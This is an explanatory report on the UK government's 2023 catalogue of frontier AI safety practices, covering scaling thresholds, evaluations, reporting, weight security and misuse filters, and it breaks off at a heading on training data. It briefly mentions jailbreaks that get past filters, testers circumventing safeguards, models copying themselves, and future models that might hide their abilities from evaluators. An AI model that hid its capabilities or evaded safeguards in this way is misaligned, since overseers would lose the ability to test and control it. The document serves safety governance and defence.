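# The UK government's 2023 document "Emerging processes for frontier AI safety"

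## Where the 2023 document came from

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) is a list of safety measures for companies that build the most capable AI models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published it on 27 October 2023, five days before governments, AI companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park for the first major international summit on AI safety. It groups 42 practices under nine broad processes, such as security controls, and imposes no legal duties. Seven of the nine processes had earlier origins, six in promises that American companies had made in Washington that July and one in an idea about risk thresholds that a small group of safety researchers was still working out.

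### Frontier AI and the choice not to legislate

DSIT used the term frontier AI for highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. In 2023 that meant the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Bard. Image generators such as DALL·E 3 fell outside the term because they do fewer kinds of task, according to *The UK's AI Safety Summit shows there is work to do*, a note by the law firm Allen & Overy. The definition sets no fixed threshold, such as an amount of computing power or a test score, so the models it covers change as the technology advances.

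Summaries of the summit's first day, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), describe AI systems that needed human prompting, generally failed when asked to plan towards a goal over time, and could do little in the outside world. Participants judged that GPT-4 and its equivalents made attacks slightly easier for less sophisticated attackers. They worried more about future systems, because existing ones had already surprised most forecasters and investment was rising.

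The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* defined safety broadly, as preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, but it covered a narrow set of systems. Within weeks, critics were calling for the summit to look beyond frontier AI, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* kept the same scope. DSIT wrote it for a very small number of companies and did not expect developers of less capable systems to consider such a range of measures.

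The document is a list rather than a law because ministers had decided in March 2023 to regulate AI without new legislation at first. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a White Paper (a formal statement of policy presented to Parliament), set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators would apply these within their own fields, initially without a statute behind them. Ministers argued that rigid new requirements could hold back innovation and would slow the government's response as the technology changed. They expected to give regulators a statutory duty to have regard to the principles later, unless monitoring showed that the scheme worked without one.

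The White Paper approach dealt with uses of AI rather than the technology itself. A chatbot that gives medical advice poses different risks from one that summarises a long article, and a sector regulator can tell them apart. The approach fits less well with the company that trained the model underneath both chatbots, because that company belongs to no single regulator's field and ministers had ruled out creating a new AI regulator. By 19 September, in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), the government was acknowledging growing concern about the safety of frontier models in particular. Under the existing approach, ministers could take a few weeks to ask companies to publish their policies and to publish a list to read them against. DSIT presented the request and the catalogue as examples of the approach's flexibility.

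### The Washington commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is only a few pages long and already uses much of the UK document's vocabulary.

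The first commitment concerns testing. A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a fixed set of problems that testers score the same way each time. In red teaming, people act as adversaries and try to misuse or compromise the system. The companies promised red teaming by their own staff and by independent experts for all major public releases of new models within the commitments' scope. They would look in particular at bias, cyber attacks, help with biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and a model's ability to use tools or copy itself.

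The companies also promised to treat unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, as core intellectual property, to limit access to staff whose jobs required it, and to set up programmes for detecting insider threats. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's permission and without having to get past its filters.

Commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than any model then released, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. An Associated Press report published by PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments called for some third-party oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House described the commitments as a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies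 intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

### September 2023: a scaling policy and a request

The UK government began formal preparations for the summit on 4 September, when it published five objectives. One was to identify measures that individual organisations should take to increase frontier AI safety, and the document became the main British paper under that objective. Three days later, the government renamed its £100 million expert group, chaired by Ian Hogarth, from the Foundation Model Taskforce to the Frontier AI Taskforce.

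On 19 September Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. This was the first safety framework, the current term for a developer's published policy on risk thresholds, evaluations and safeguards for severe risks. Anthropic modelled it loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) pairs a description of dangerous capabilities with the security a developer needs to store such a model's weights and the precautions it needs to deploy the model. A chess program is at ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, which is for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. ASL-3 is for models that substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show low-level autonomy.

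The part that mattered most for the British document was Anthropic's promise to pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements for their level. Anthropic had not yet written the requirements for ASL-4, but it committed to defining that level's evaluations before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

Anthropic credited the underlying framework to Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR. The UK government had just appointed Christiano as an adviser to the Frontier AI Taskforce, and he sat on the expert panel that reviewed *Frontier AI*, the government's discussion paper on capabilities and risks that accompanied the summit. The catalogue's acknowledgements also list the Alignment Research Center. The idea could have reached the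 government through any of these connections, although DSIT credited no one in particular with it. Policy proposals also had some influence on Anthropic, which said it had designed its commitments partly in the spirit of those emerging in the UK, the EU and the US.

In the same month, the Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The UK government said on a companion page to the catalogue that the request covered nine areas of AI safety, which are the catalogue's nine processes. The companies' answers on the summit website follow the same headings, so DSIT's list also served as a questionnaire.

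### How DSIT assembled the nine processes

DSIT grouped the processes by theme and did not rank them. The counts of practices come from DSIT. The right-hand column matches the processes to the text of the July commitments.

| Process | Practices | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible capability scaling | 7 | The emerging idea behind Anthropic's policy |
| Model evaluations and red teaming | 4 | July commitment on internal and external red teaming |
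| Model reporting and information sharing | 3 | July commitments on sharing risk information and on public reports about models |
| Security controls including securing model weights | 8 | July commitment on protecting unreleased weights |
| Reporting structure for vulnerabilities | 3 | July commitment on rewarding outsiders who report flaws |
| Identifiers of AI-generated material | 3 | July commitment on watermarks and records of origin |
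| Prioritising research on risks posed by AI | 4 | July commitment on research into societal risks |
| Preventing and monitoring model misuse | 6 | DSIT's addition |
| Data input controls and audits | 4 | DSIT's addition |

DSIT reduced the eight July commitments to six processes by combining those on information sharing and public reporting and dropping one. The dropped commitment was to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, which is more a goal for the technology than a safety measure. DSIT also broadened what it borrowed. The July commitment on research dealt mainly with bias, discrimination and privacy, and DSIT added the controllability of models, their robustness against attack and the science of evaluation. It expanded security the most, from a paragraph about weights and insiders to eight practices that cover suppliers, staff screening and incident response.

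Responsible capability scaling means deciding in advance which safeguards each level of risk requires, and preparing to pause if those safeguards are not ready. Most of the other eight processes provide either evidence for that decision or safeguards it might require.

DSIT said it added two items to the Washington list because managing the risks would probably require more than the companies had promised in July. The additions were not always new to the companies. Anthropic's September policy, for example, already described a classifier model that screened users' prompts for harmful requests, one form of misuse monitoring.

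The acknowledgements list the groups and individuals who commented on drafts, discussed research questions or suggested practices. They include research institutes and policy groups such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the Alignment Research Center, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for Long Term Resilience, the Future of Life Institute, the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The British Computer Society, a professional body, also contributed, as did four academics from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The list includes no AI developers, but DSIT shared the document before publication with the companies that were about to publish their own policies. DSIT did not disclose what any of them said about it.

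Some of the practices were already in use at some companies, and others were proposals that academics and civil society groups were discussing. DSIT said so in general terms but seldom marked which were which, so a reader in October 2023 could not easily tell an established practice, such as publishing a model card (a short public report on a model's abilities and limits), from a proposal that no company had tried.

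### Publication, Bletchley and the new institute

The catalogue and the company policies were published together on 27 October. DSIT's press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, listed six companies: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. The companion page lists a seventh, Inflection. Donelan called the publication "the start of the conversation". In the release, Adam Leon Smith of the British Computer Society, which was one of the contributors, said the processes set "a new bar".

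DSIT also wrote in the release that several companies were already practising responsible capability scaling. But Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the company policies with the 42 practices soon afterwards and found that only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Anthropic welcomed the government's support for the idea in its reply to the British request, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, and said it wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy.

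The summit followed on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight governments signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, which placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on frontier AI developers and encouraged them to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Donelan chaired a session on how developers should scale capability responsibly. Its agenda covered risk thresholds, risk assessments and safeguards that developers commit to in advance, and closely follows the catalogue's first process. The session's summary says the companies had made significant progress but that their policies had to develop further within "months, not years". It also describes company policies as "just the baseline" and no replacement for government standards and regulation. That is a striking statement from a session chaired by a British minister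 seven months after a White Paper that put off legislation, though the UK published the summaries as host of the summit and not as its own policy.

On the second day, governments and companies agreed a plan for testing frontier models before and after release. The participating companies said they would support independent evaluation of their next models. Governments planned to work towards shared testing methods and, eventually, shared standards, according to the UK government's *Safety testing chair's statement of session outcomes, 2 November 2023* (2023).

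Britain's contribution to the plan was the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced on 26 October as the next step after the Taskforce. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) said AISI would evaluate advanced AI systems, carry out basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. AISI would not be a regulator, certify any system as safe, or take responsibility for a decision to release one. The paper cited the catalogue on one point, the value of evaluation by outsiders free of commercial pressure, and described a key role for government in providing it. The institute became the AI Security Institute in 2025 and is still part of DSIT.

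In a written statement on 9 November, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers said the UK had published its overview of safety processes "to share best practice" and that seven companies had responded with policies of their own. This slightly simplified the sequence, because Donelan had asked for the policies in September and the government and companies published on the same day. The phrase "best practice" is harder to reconcile with the press release of 27 October, in which DSIT wrote that safety best practices for frontier AI development "have not yet been established".

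## How the document links risk thresholds, model testing and reporting

The document's first three processes form a sequence of decisions. A developer sets risk limits and safeguards before training a model, tests the model at intervals to see how close it is to those limits, and acts on the results. The developer also shares information with governments throughout, so that they can follow what it is doing.

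Much of this had already been published. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (May 2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a workflow in which test results feed a risk assessment, the assessment informs decisions about training, release and security, and the developer reports the results and the assessment to outsiders. Their co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and of three organisations that DSIT later thanked for help with the catalogue. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023), METR put more emphasis on limits set in advance. It asked each developer to specify the dangerous capabilities it could not yet handle, the protections it would need, its testing procedure, its response if a model passed the limit, and how others could check that it had kept its commitments. DSIT's seven scaling practices cover all of these.

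### Setting a threshold

The UK government puts risk assessment first, and wants developers to assess a model's risks both before training it and before releasing it. It wants the earlier assessment because a dangerous model can cause harm without any public release, if someone steals or leaks it or if something goes wrong during internal deployment (the developer's own use of the model). The assessment should try to cover every plausible and consequential risk, including severe but unlikely harms. It draws on test results, the record of earlier models, outside expertise and audits of the training data, and it takes the model's benefits into account. A developer might repeat it after changing the model substantially, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data) or connecting it to new tools.

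The second practice is to set risk thresholds. DSIT uses "threshold" to mean a risk assessment result that triggers a particular action to reduce risk. A developer starts with an outcome it wants to avoid, such as releasing a system that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. It then translates that outcome into specific, testable observations, so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met the threshold. This allows the developer to plan its response before it is under pressure, and outsiders to check whether it responded.

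DSIT gave an example of an outcome but not of a testable observation, which is the harder part. In *Responsible Scaling*, Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's policy with this part of the catalogue and found that experts could easily disagree about whether a model had met Anthropic's thresholds. ASL-3, for example, depended on what counts as a substantial increase in risk. A tentative threshold for ASL-4 depended on AI becoming the main source of risk in a field such as biological weapons, so the limit would change with the risk from other sources. If the yearly risk of biological misuse without AI rose to 10%, the risk from AI could also reach 10% before stricter safeguards took effect. Anderson-Samways and colleagues preferred absolute limits and thought that a government or industry body should eventually write standard ones.

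Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of threshold that DSIT conflated. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a certain kind of software flaw. DSIT defined its thresholds in terms of risk and linked them to dangerous capabilities, but referred to "capabilities thresholds" in its practice on accountability without explaining the change.

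Developers can test capabilities fairly directly, but estimates of the risk from AI are still highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. DSIT's two steps can work in the same way, with the outcome as the risk threshold and the testable observation as the capability threshold. But Koessler and colleagues note that DSIT offered only high-level guidance on how to do this.

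DSIT doubted that any fixed set of tests would reliably detect every risk. It allowed developers to consider wider evidence, including odd results from exploratory testing, expert forecasts, warnings from other companies, and the possibility that someone will combine the model with another. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for observers to agree on whether a model has breached a risk threshold, because an expert's forecast is more open to interpretation than a test result.

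### Buffers against overshooting

Developers test models at intervals, so a model can pass a risk threshold between tests. DSIT therefore proposed a lower buffer threshold, so that safeguards are in place before the model reaches the level of greatest concern. It did not suggest how large the buffer should be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) had put numbers on the same idea a month earlier. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, roughly the computing power needed to train a model of the same ability without improved training methods. It promised to test after every fourfold increase and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the point that triggers a test and the level of concern. A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test would be tested again at four times that effective compute, and would then need about half as much again to reach the level of concern. Anthropic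 also tested every three months, because fine-tuning and new tools can make a model more capable without a larger training run. Acting early has remained part of company practice, and Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies safeguards before a model reaches its critical capability levels.

A developer that sets a wider buffer will more often stop for a model that turns out to be harmless. METR warned that tests for catastrophic risks were so new that developers might not be able to catch early warnings without constant false alarms. DSIT asked for deliberately conservative thresholds but did not discuss how to weigh the drawback of unnecessary stops.

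### Safeguards, staged release and pauses

For each threshold, the UK government wants developers to commit in advance to take certain steps only if specific safeguards are in place. The developer then assesses the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the safeguards working. This check is necessary because the developer chooses the safeguards before it has seen the model, and they may prove too weak. The government lets developers set the standard for acceptable residual risk. It mentions one possible standard, "as low as reasonably practicable", which is a familiar test in British safety regulation.

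The safeguards a model needs also depend on what the developer plans to do with it. DSIT distinguished further training, small-scale use such as internal deployment, large-scale release through an API (an interface that lets customers use a model running on the developer's machines), the addition of tools or internet access, and irreversible steps such as publishing the weights. A company might need better security before its own staff use a model, but not need misuse filters until customers have access. Some models are dangerous even to possess, because the developer may be unable to prevent their theft.

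DSIT advised developers to begin with small or reversible releases, so that they have a chance to notice harm while they can still limit it. Shevlane and colleagues had also described safe deployment as gradual, with developers widening access as evidence of safety builds up. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible release, because the developer can't recall them and users may be able to remove the safeguards. DSIT nevertheless accepted that the benefits of open models for researchers, including safety researchers, could sometimes outweigh the risks.

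The fifth practice is to prepare to pause training, or to reduce access to a released model, if the model reaches a threshold before the safeguards are ready. The fifth practice covers only preparation, and the obligation to stop comes from the third, in which the developer promises to proceed only with certain safeguards. To prepare, DSIT suggests warning customers that their access may be reduced and planning how to limit the disruption.

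Shevlane and colleagues were more practical about how a company can prepare for a pause. They advised developers not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date, and to have other useful work ready for computers left idle by a pause. Rivals are a harder problem because, as Anderson-Samways and colleagues pointed out, customers may leave a company that pauses for a less careful one that doesn't. METR had proposed an exception for extreme cases, in which a developer could continue scaling if it considered its competitors' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other options, and openly told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. DSIT included no such exception and proposed no way for companies to coordinate a pause.

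Under the sixth practice, developers should regularly update governments and other AI companies on how they assess and reduce risk, including which tests they run and which teams are involved. This practice leads into the process on reporting. Under the seventh, on accountability, the board might approve the scaling policy, named individuals might be responsible for key decisions, and the company should separate roles so that staff can check one another's work. DSIT also wanted outsiders to be able to verify that a company follows its policy, but did not specify how.

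Anderson-Samways and colleagues counted 27 detailed recommendations within these seven practices. Four researchers each picked the six they considered necessary for a scaling policy to reduce catastrophic risk significantly, and eight recommendations were picked by at least two of them. Those eight included preparing to pause, telling governments about a crossed threshold and outside verification, but not buffers or staged release. They supported verification because outsiders otherwise cannot reliably tell whether a model has crossed a threshold or whether the company has kept its promises. Anthropic's policy called for external audits only at ASL-4, but Anderson-Samways and colleagues wanted outsiders to check its test results starting at ASL-3.

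### What to test for, and when

A threshold is only as good as the tests behind it. The UK government lists several kinds of risk for those tests to cover:

- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as writing code that exploits software flaws, deceiving people, or helping someone develop biological, chemical or radiological weapons.
- **Controllability**, meaning any tendency of a model to use its abilities in ways that neither its developer nor its users want. DSIT's example is a model that can copy itself to other computers and run there.
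- **Societal harms**, such as bias and discrimination.
- **System security**, including resistance to attacks on the model itself.

The document recommends that developers test at four points in a model's lifecycle. Before training, they test earlier or similar models to learn how dangerous capabilities grow with size and to forecast those of the new model. During training and fine-tuning, they test at preset checkpoints to look for undesirable properties and check the forecast. They may adjust or pause training based on the results.

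The most extensive tests come after training and before release. How intensive they are should depend on the model's capabilities and novelty, its expected uses and the number of people it will affect. After release, developers test at regular intervals, especially when a major update has made earlier results out of date. Bad results can then lead to stronger safeguards, temporary limits on access or a return to an earlier version. DSIT also wants businesses that build products on a model to test it in their own setting, which they can do only if the developer gives them enough information.

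These tests can easily underestimate a model, because they only show what it can do under certain conditions, and better prompting may improve its performance. Anderson-Samways and colleagues cite research in which a language model performed better after users offered it a $300,000 tip for a better answer. They also worried that future models might hide their abilities from evaluators. DSIT acknowledged that many relevant properties had no accepted test and that nobody knew how well existing tests predicted real behaviour. Its fourth evaluation practice is to support research into better methods and to share the results unless they would help someone cause harm.

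### What outside evaluators should get

DSIT wanted models to be tested by independent evaluators with relevant expertise and as few conflicts of interest as practical. It particularly wanted this testing before release, when the findings can still affect the decision to release the model, which the developer cannot reverse. The detail about access is the most useful part of the practice, because without it a company could comply by giving an outsider a few days with the public chatbot.

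DSIT said evaluators should have enough time, and that they should get more as models become riskier or harder to assess. It named no minimum, although Shevlane and colleagues had suggested that industry standards or regulation could require one. Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune the model, since anyone who obtained the weights could do the same. They should be able to test a version without safeguards too. If a model refuses every request for help with a cyberattack, an evaluator learns that the refusals work but not what would happen if a user got around them.

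It would help evaluators predict what a larger model could do if they had access to families of similar models that differ in only one or two respects, such as size or training data. Evaluators should also be able to examine the other parts of a finished product, including its filters and plug-ins, because an attacker may find a weakness in any of them. DSIT wanted evaluators to be free to share and discuss their results, except for proprietary information and findings that could cause substantial harm or distort competition.

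Giving evaluators generous access to a model increases the risk of theft, because a copy on an evaluator's computer could be stolen and a version without safeguards would be especially attractive to a thief. DSIT therefore suggested that evaluators use an interface that prevents them from downloading the model, unless the developer can be sure of adequate security elsewhere. Tests that touch on national security may need a secure room and officials with clearance. These arrangements take time to set up, so early access is more important than it might appear from DSIT's brief advice on time.

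### What governments should learn

The reporting process is meant to narrow the gap between what developers know about their models and what everyone else knows. Here DSIT did distinguish established practices from new ones, writing that model cards were already in use while other items were "areas for future consideration".

The UK government separates general information about a company's risk management from information about a particular model. Companies would update authorities on their internal governance regularly, for example every 12 months. Reports about a particular model would follow its development.

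| Stage | What governments should learn |
|---|---|
| Before training | Intended uses, design and training data; the maximum computing power, its location and its supplier; evidence from smaller models; planned tests and predicted dangerous capabilities; why the risk of training is acceptable |
| During training | Test results at each checkpoint, including dangerous capabilities and whether the developer expected them; major changes of plan; outside changes that affect the risk, such as a new AI tool that could work with the model |
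| At deployment | Test results, the limits of the tests, and the evaluators' time, access and independence; capabilities and risks with and without safeguards; plans for monitoring and for responding to incidents |

The most demanding item comes before training, when a developer has to explain why the run is safe enough to begin. This explanation resembles a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. DSIT asked for the explanation but did not give the authority any power over whether the run goes ahead. Shevlane and colleagues had gone further, suggesting that in a mature system a risky training run could require approval from a regulator or an external auditor.

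It was also somewhat unclear who would read these reports. DSIT defined a "relevant government authority" as a national or intergovernmental body with a mandate to receive them. It acknowledged that such bodies might still be under development, and AISI did not yet exist.

Governments would receive the fullest reports and could pass commercially sensitive details to industry in combined or anonymous form. Other developers would get lessons about risk management and some details of incidents. Customers would learn which uses the developer prohibits, and the public would get summaries. Companies should leave out of public reports anything that exposes a model's weaknesses or helps others acquire dangerous capabilities, unless publishing it would sufficiently reduce the risk. Since a company could use these grounds for withholding information to hide embarrassing results, DSIT suggested that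 an independent expert panel might oversee decisions about what to withhold.

Incident reports cover two kinds of event. One is any compromise of the company's security or systems. The other is any case in which an AI system causes substantial harm or comes close to it, whether or not the developer has released the system. The second definition includes near-misses, and it also covers accidents during training or internal deployment, which outsiders might never hear about otherwise. According to DSIT, a report could contain:

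- a description of the incident, with its location and its start and end dates
- the people or organisations affected and the harm they suffered
- the models involved
- who is responsible for managing the response
- how the company could have avoided the incident

DSIT wanted companies to report signs of more severe risks "as soon as possible". It did not define substantial harm or explain how close to harm an event must come to count as a near-miss.

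### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical case, a developer wants to avoid releasing a model that significantly increases the risk of cyberattacks. It builds 100 simulated company networks and counts how many the model can break into without human help. After consulting security experts, it sets its threshold at 60 networks and a buffer at 40.

The developer also commits to continue training a model that reaches 40 only with stronger protection for the weights and tighter limits on staff access. It will release a model that reaches 60 only with identity checks on customers and filters that block requests for help with attacks.

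| Point of testing | Forecast | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous model, before training | None | 12 |
| A quarter of the way through training | 16 | 18 |
| Halfway | 22 | 27 |
| Three quarters | 29 | 44 |
| End of training | 36 | Not yet known |

At the third checkpoint the model has crossed the buffer. The remaining training would take three weeks, but the security work needs another six.

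Here the developer has to pause, because it promised to continue only with the stronger security, which isn't ready. The jump in the score shows why the buffer is useful. The model gained 17 points between the last two checkpoints, and an equal gain in the final quarter would take it to 61, just past the threshold, with three weeks of security work still to do. If it gained only 9 points, as it did in the quarter before that jump, it would finish at 53. The developer can't know which will happen, and its forecast has already proved 15 points too low.

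At the same point, the developer should tell the authorities about the score and that it was unexpected. Checkpoint results belong in the updates during training, although DSIT set no deadline for reporting them. Meeting a risk threshold also calls for a separate notice with proposed safeguards, but DSIT did not specify whether crossing a buffer counts as meeting one.

A manager who wanted to carry on could still argue that the model's true success rate might be below 40%, because a score of 44 on 100 independent tasks has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Under DSIT's standard for observers, the developer should have decided beforehand whether one score is enough. If it didn't, the manager can ask for another test in the hope of a score below 40.

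Or suppose that outside evaluators fine-tune a version of the model without safeguards, and it scores 58. The developer now has two results for the same model, one of them almost at the threshold. DSIT gave no rule for choosing between them, though its reasons for giving evaluators this access support using the higher one, because someone who stole the model could fine-tune it too. Anthropic had such a rule for its ASL-3 threshold, which counted anything a model could do after further work costing less than 1% of the cost of training it.

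The manager could also propose raising the buffer to 50. DSIT expected developers to refine their thresholds as they learned more, and did not rule out changing them during a training run after an inconvenient result. This is probably the most serious gap in the scaling process, because a developer that can change its threshold at that point is not bound by it. The practices on board approval and outside verification would make such a change harder to hide, but would not prevent it. METR had asked developers not to change their policies in a rushed or opaque way.

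Anthropic's policy specifies what happens if a test triggers before the security measures are ready. The company pauses training and investigates whether the test was too cautious. If it was, the company writes new tests and updates its policy before training continues. If the model is close to the next level of risk, training stays paused until the company has defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model has already passed that level, staff immediately lock down the weights and senior managers consider deleting them. DSIT's text contains no comparable instructions.

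One such case arose in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

Suppose the invented developer pauses for six weeks, finishes the security work and completes the training. The final score is 63. The developer tells the authorities that the model has met the threshold and adds the filters and identity checks. Expert testers try to get around these safeguards and still succeed on 7 of the 100 networks.

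DSIT gave no figure for acceptable residual risk to compare the 7 with. Before release, the developer has to reassess the risk, consider further safeguards and inform the authorities again, but the text doesn't require it to wait for a reply. The advice on staged release is clearer. The developer should start with a small group of customers before opening the model to everyone. It also has good reason not to publish the weights, because the filters and identity checks would not protect a copy running on someone else's computer.

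Two months later, a customer gets past the filters and uses the model to enter a hospital's network. Hospital staff stop the attack before it does any damage. If the harm would have been substantial, this is a near-miss under DSIT's definition and the developer should report it. The developer knows what the report could contain, but has to decide for itself whether "as soon as possible" means that evening or several weeks later, after an internal investigation.

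## Security, misuse, data and the other protective practices

The developer in the worked example relied on protected weights, filters and identity checks. DSIT described safeguards like these in the catalogue's other six processes, which contain 28 of the 42 practices. These processes vary a lot in detail. The advice on misuse describes a fairly complete system that a company could build, while much of the security advice would suit any large organisation, and the request for research is so broad that almost any developer could claim to comply.

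### Security advice with little about weights

The UK government's eight security practices are meant to protect developers' suppliers, buildings, staff and computers as well as the model itself. Most of the advice comes from two British agencies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which covers physical and personnel security.

NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) had already advised developers to get data and software from trusted suppliers, record changes to models and datasets, teach staff about attacks on machine learning, and log users' queries. The first six security practices give much of the same advice. Logging matters because some attacks involve asking a model many questions, for example to build an imitation of it from the answers. A fall in a model's performance can be a sign of an attack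 or of data unlike its training data, and DSIT wanted developers to investigate either way. It also wanted them to keep earlier versions of their models and data so that they could return to a safe version after a break-in.

The seventh practice follows NPSA's *Protective security risk management* almost step by step, and a bank could use the same procedure unchanged. A company identifies its assets, ranks them, identifies threats, assesses the risks and records them in a register. It then writes a strategy, plans how to carry it out and reviews the results.

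The eighth practice deals with insiders. NPSA's *Role based protective security risk assessment guidance* defines an insider as anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them, which includes contractors and former employees. DSIT asked organisations to have their boards take responsibility for security, match screening to the risk of each role, and monitor people throughout their careers.

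The process has "securing model weights" in its title, but DSIT otherwise mentioned weights only in a one-line summary of the second practice, as an example of an asset. The White House commitments were much shorter but more specific. Besides the limits on staff access, they required a secure environment for storing and using the weights. The NCSC had also been more specific about protecting models and data. It recommended encryption, multi-factor authentication and, where necessary, controls that require two people to act together, all of which DSIT left out.

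A plan written specifically for weights came the following year from RAND (2024), a research organisation that had contributed to the catalogue. After interviewing 32 experts, its researchers urged developers to:

- keep all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- harden the interfaces through which staff and customers use the model, so that nobody can extract the weights through them
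- hire outside testers who can imitate serious attackers
- adopt confidential computing, which protects data even while a program is using it

These measures take advantage of two unusual features of frontier model weights. The weights fill terabytes of storage, so a company has a better chance of noticing or blocking a thief who tries to copy them, and most work with a model doesn't require anyone to read the full set. RAND thought developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, but it also thought nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers.

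DSIT's broad approach does have an advantage, because training techniques are worth stealing as well as weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) looked at techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A company can lock weights on a few servers, but its researchers know the techniques and can reveal them in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore put the most emphasis on dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. DSIT's advice on staff and documents is more useful for protecting techniques than for protecting weights, though it didn't include dividing up knowledge in this way.

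### Misuse: from a single request to withdrawing the model

DSIT wrote the misuse process for models that customers use through an API, which gives the developer several chances to stop a harmful request.

A filter can block or reword a harmful request before it reaches the model. The developer can also train the model to refuse, using human or AI feedback on its answers, and give it standing instructions to ignore harmful requests. Another method, rejection sampling, has the model produce several answers and sends the user only those that score as least harmful. A second filter then checks the model's output. Each layer may catch something that another missed, including some jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. DSIT suggested training filters on examples of jailbreaks. It also warned developers to handle the filters carefully, since someone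 could use a classifier that detects aggressive answers to train a more aggressive model.

If a filter blocks several of a customer's requests in quick succession, the customer may be looking for a way around it. The UK government suggested responses ranging from a warning to a ban, with a right of appeal. Identity checks stop a banned customer from opening another account, and developers could make them stricter for more dangerous models or heavy use. Some kinds of access, such as fine-tuning or looser filters, might be open only to verified users at established companies, non-profits and universities. This partly conflicts with the document's research process, in which DSIT wanted independent researchers to have access too.

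If misuse is severe or persistent, the developer should be able to go back to an earlier version of the model or withdraw it altogether. DSIT suggested running practice drills and deciding beforehand who must approve a withdrawal, what kinds of misuse would justify one and how quickly it should happen. Customers should know that the model could be withdrawn, especially if they use it where a failure could endanger people.

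DSIT paid unusual attention to the drawbacks of these practices for ordinary users. Filters can block a safety researcher or someone looking for help with self-harm, and monitoring reduces everyone's privacy. Investigators of serious misuse may need logs from several months earlier, but keeping everyone's logs that long may be disproportionate. DSIT wanted developers to measure these drawbacks by interviewing users, comparing models with and without a given safeguard, and checking samples of blocked requests for mistakes.

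A filter's error rate can be calculated in more than one way. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and its filter blocks 2,000. Reviewers check 200 of the blocked requests and find that 50 were harmless. At that rate, the filter wrongly blocks about 500 requests a day, which is a quarter of its blocks but only one in every 2,000 requests. A company could report either figure as the filter's error rate, and the two give very different impressions. Neither measures how many harmful requests got through, which is why DSIT also recommended red teaming and random audits of the logs.

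DSIT set no standard for how often a filter may let harmful content through or block harmless content. No developer has eliminated these errors since, and AISI could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

### Controls on training data

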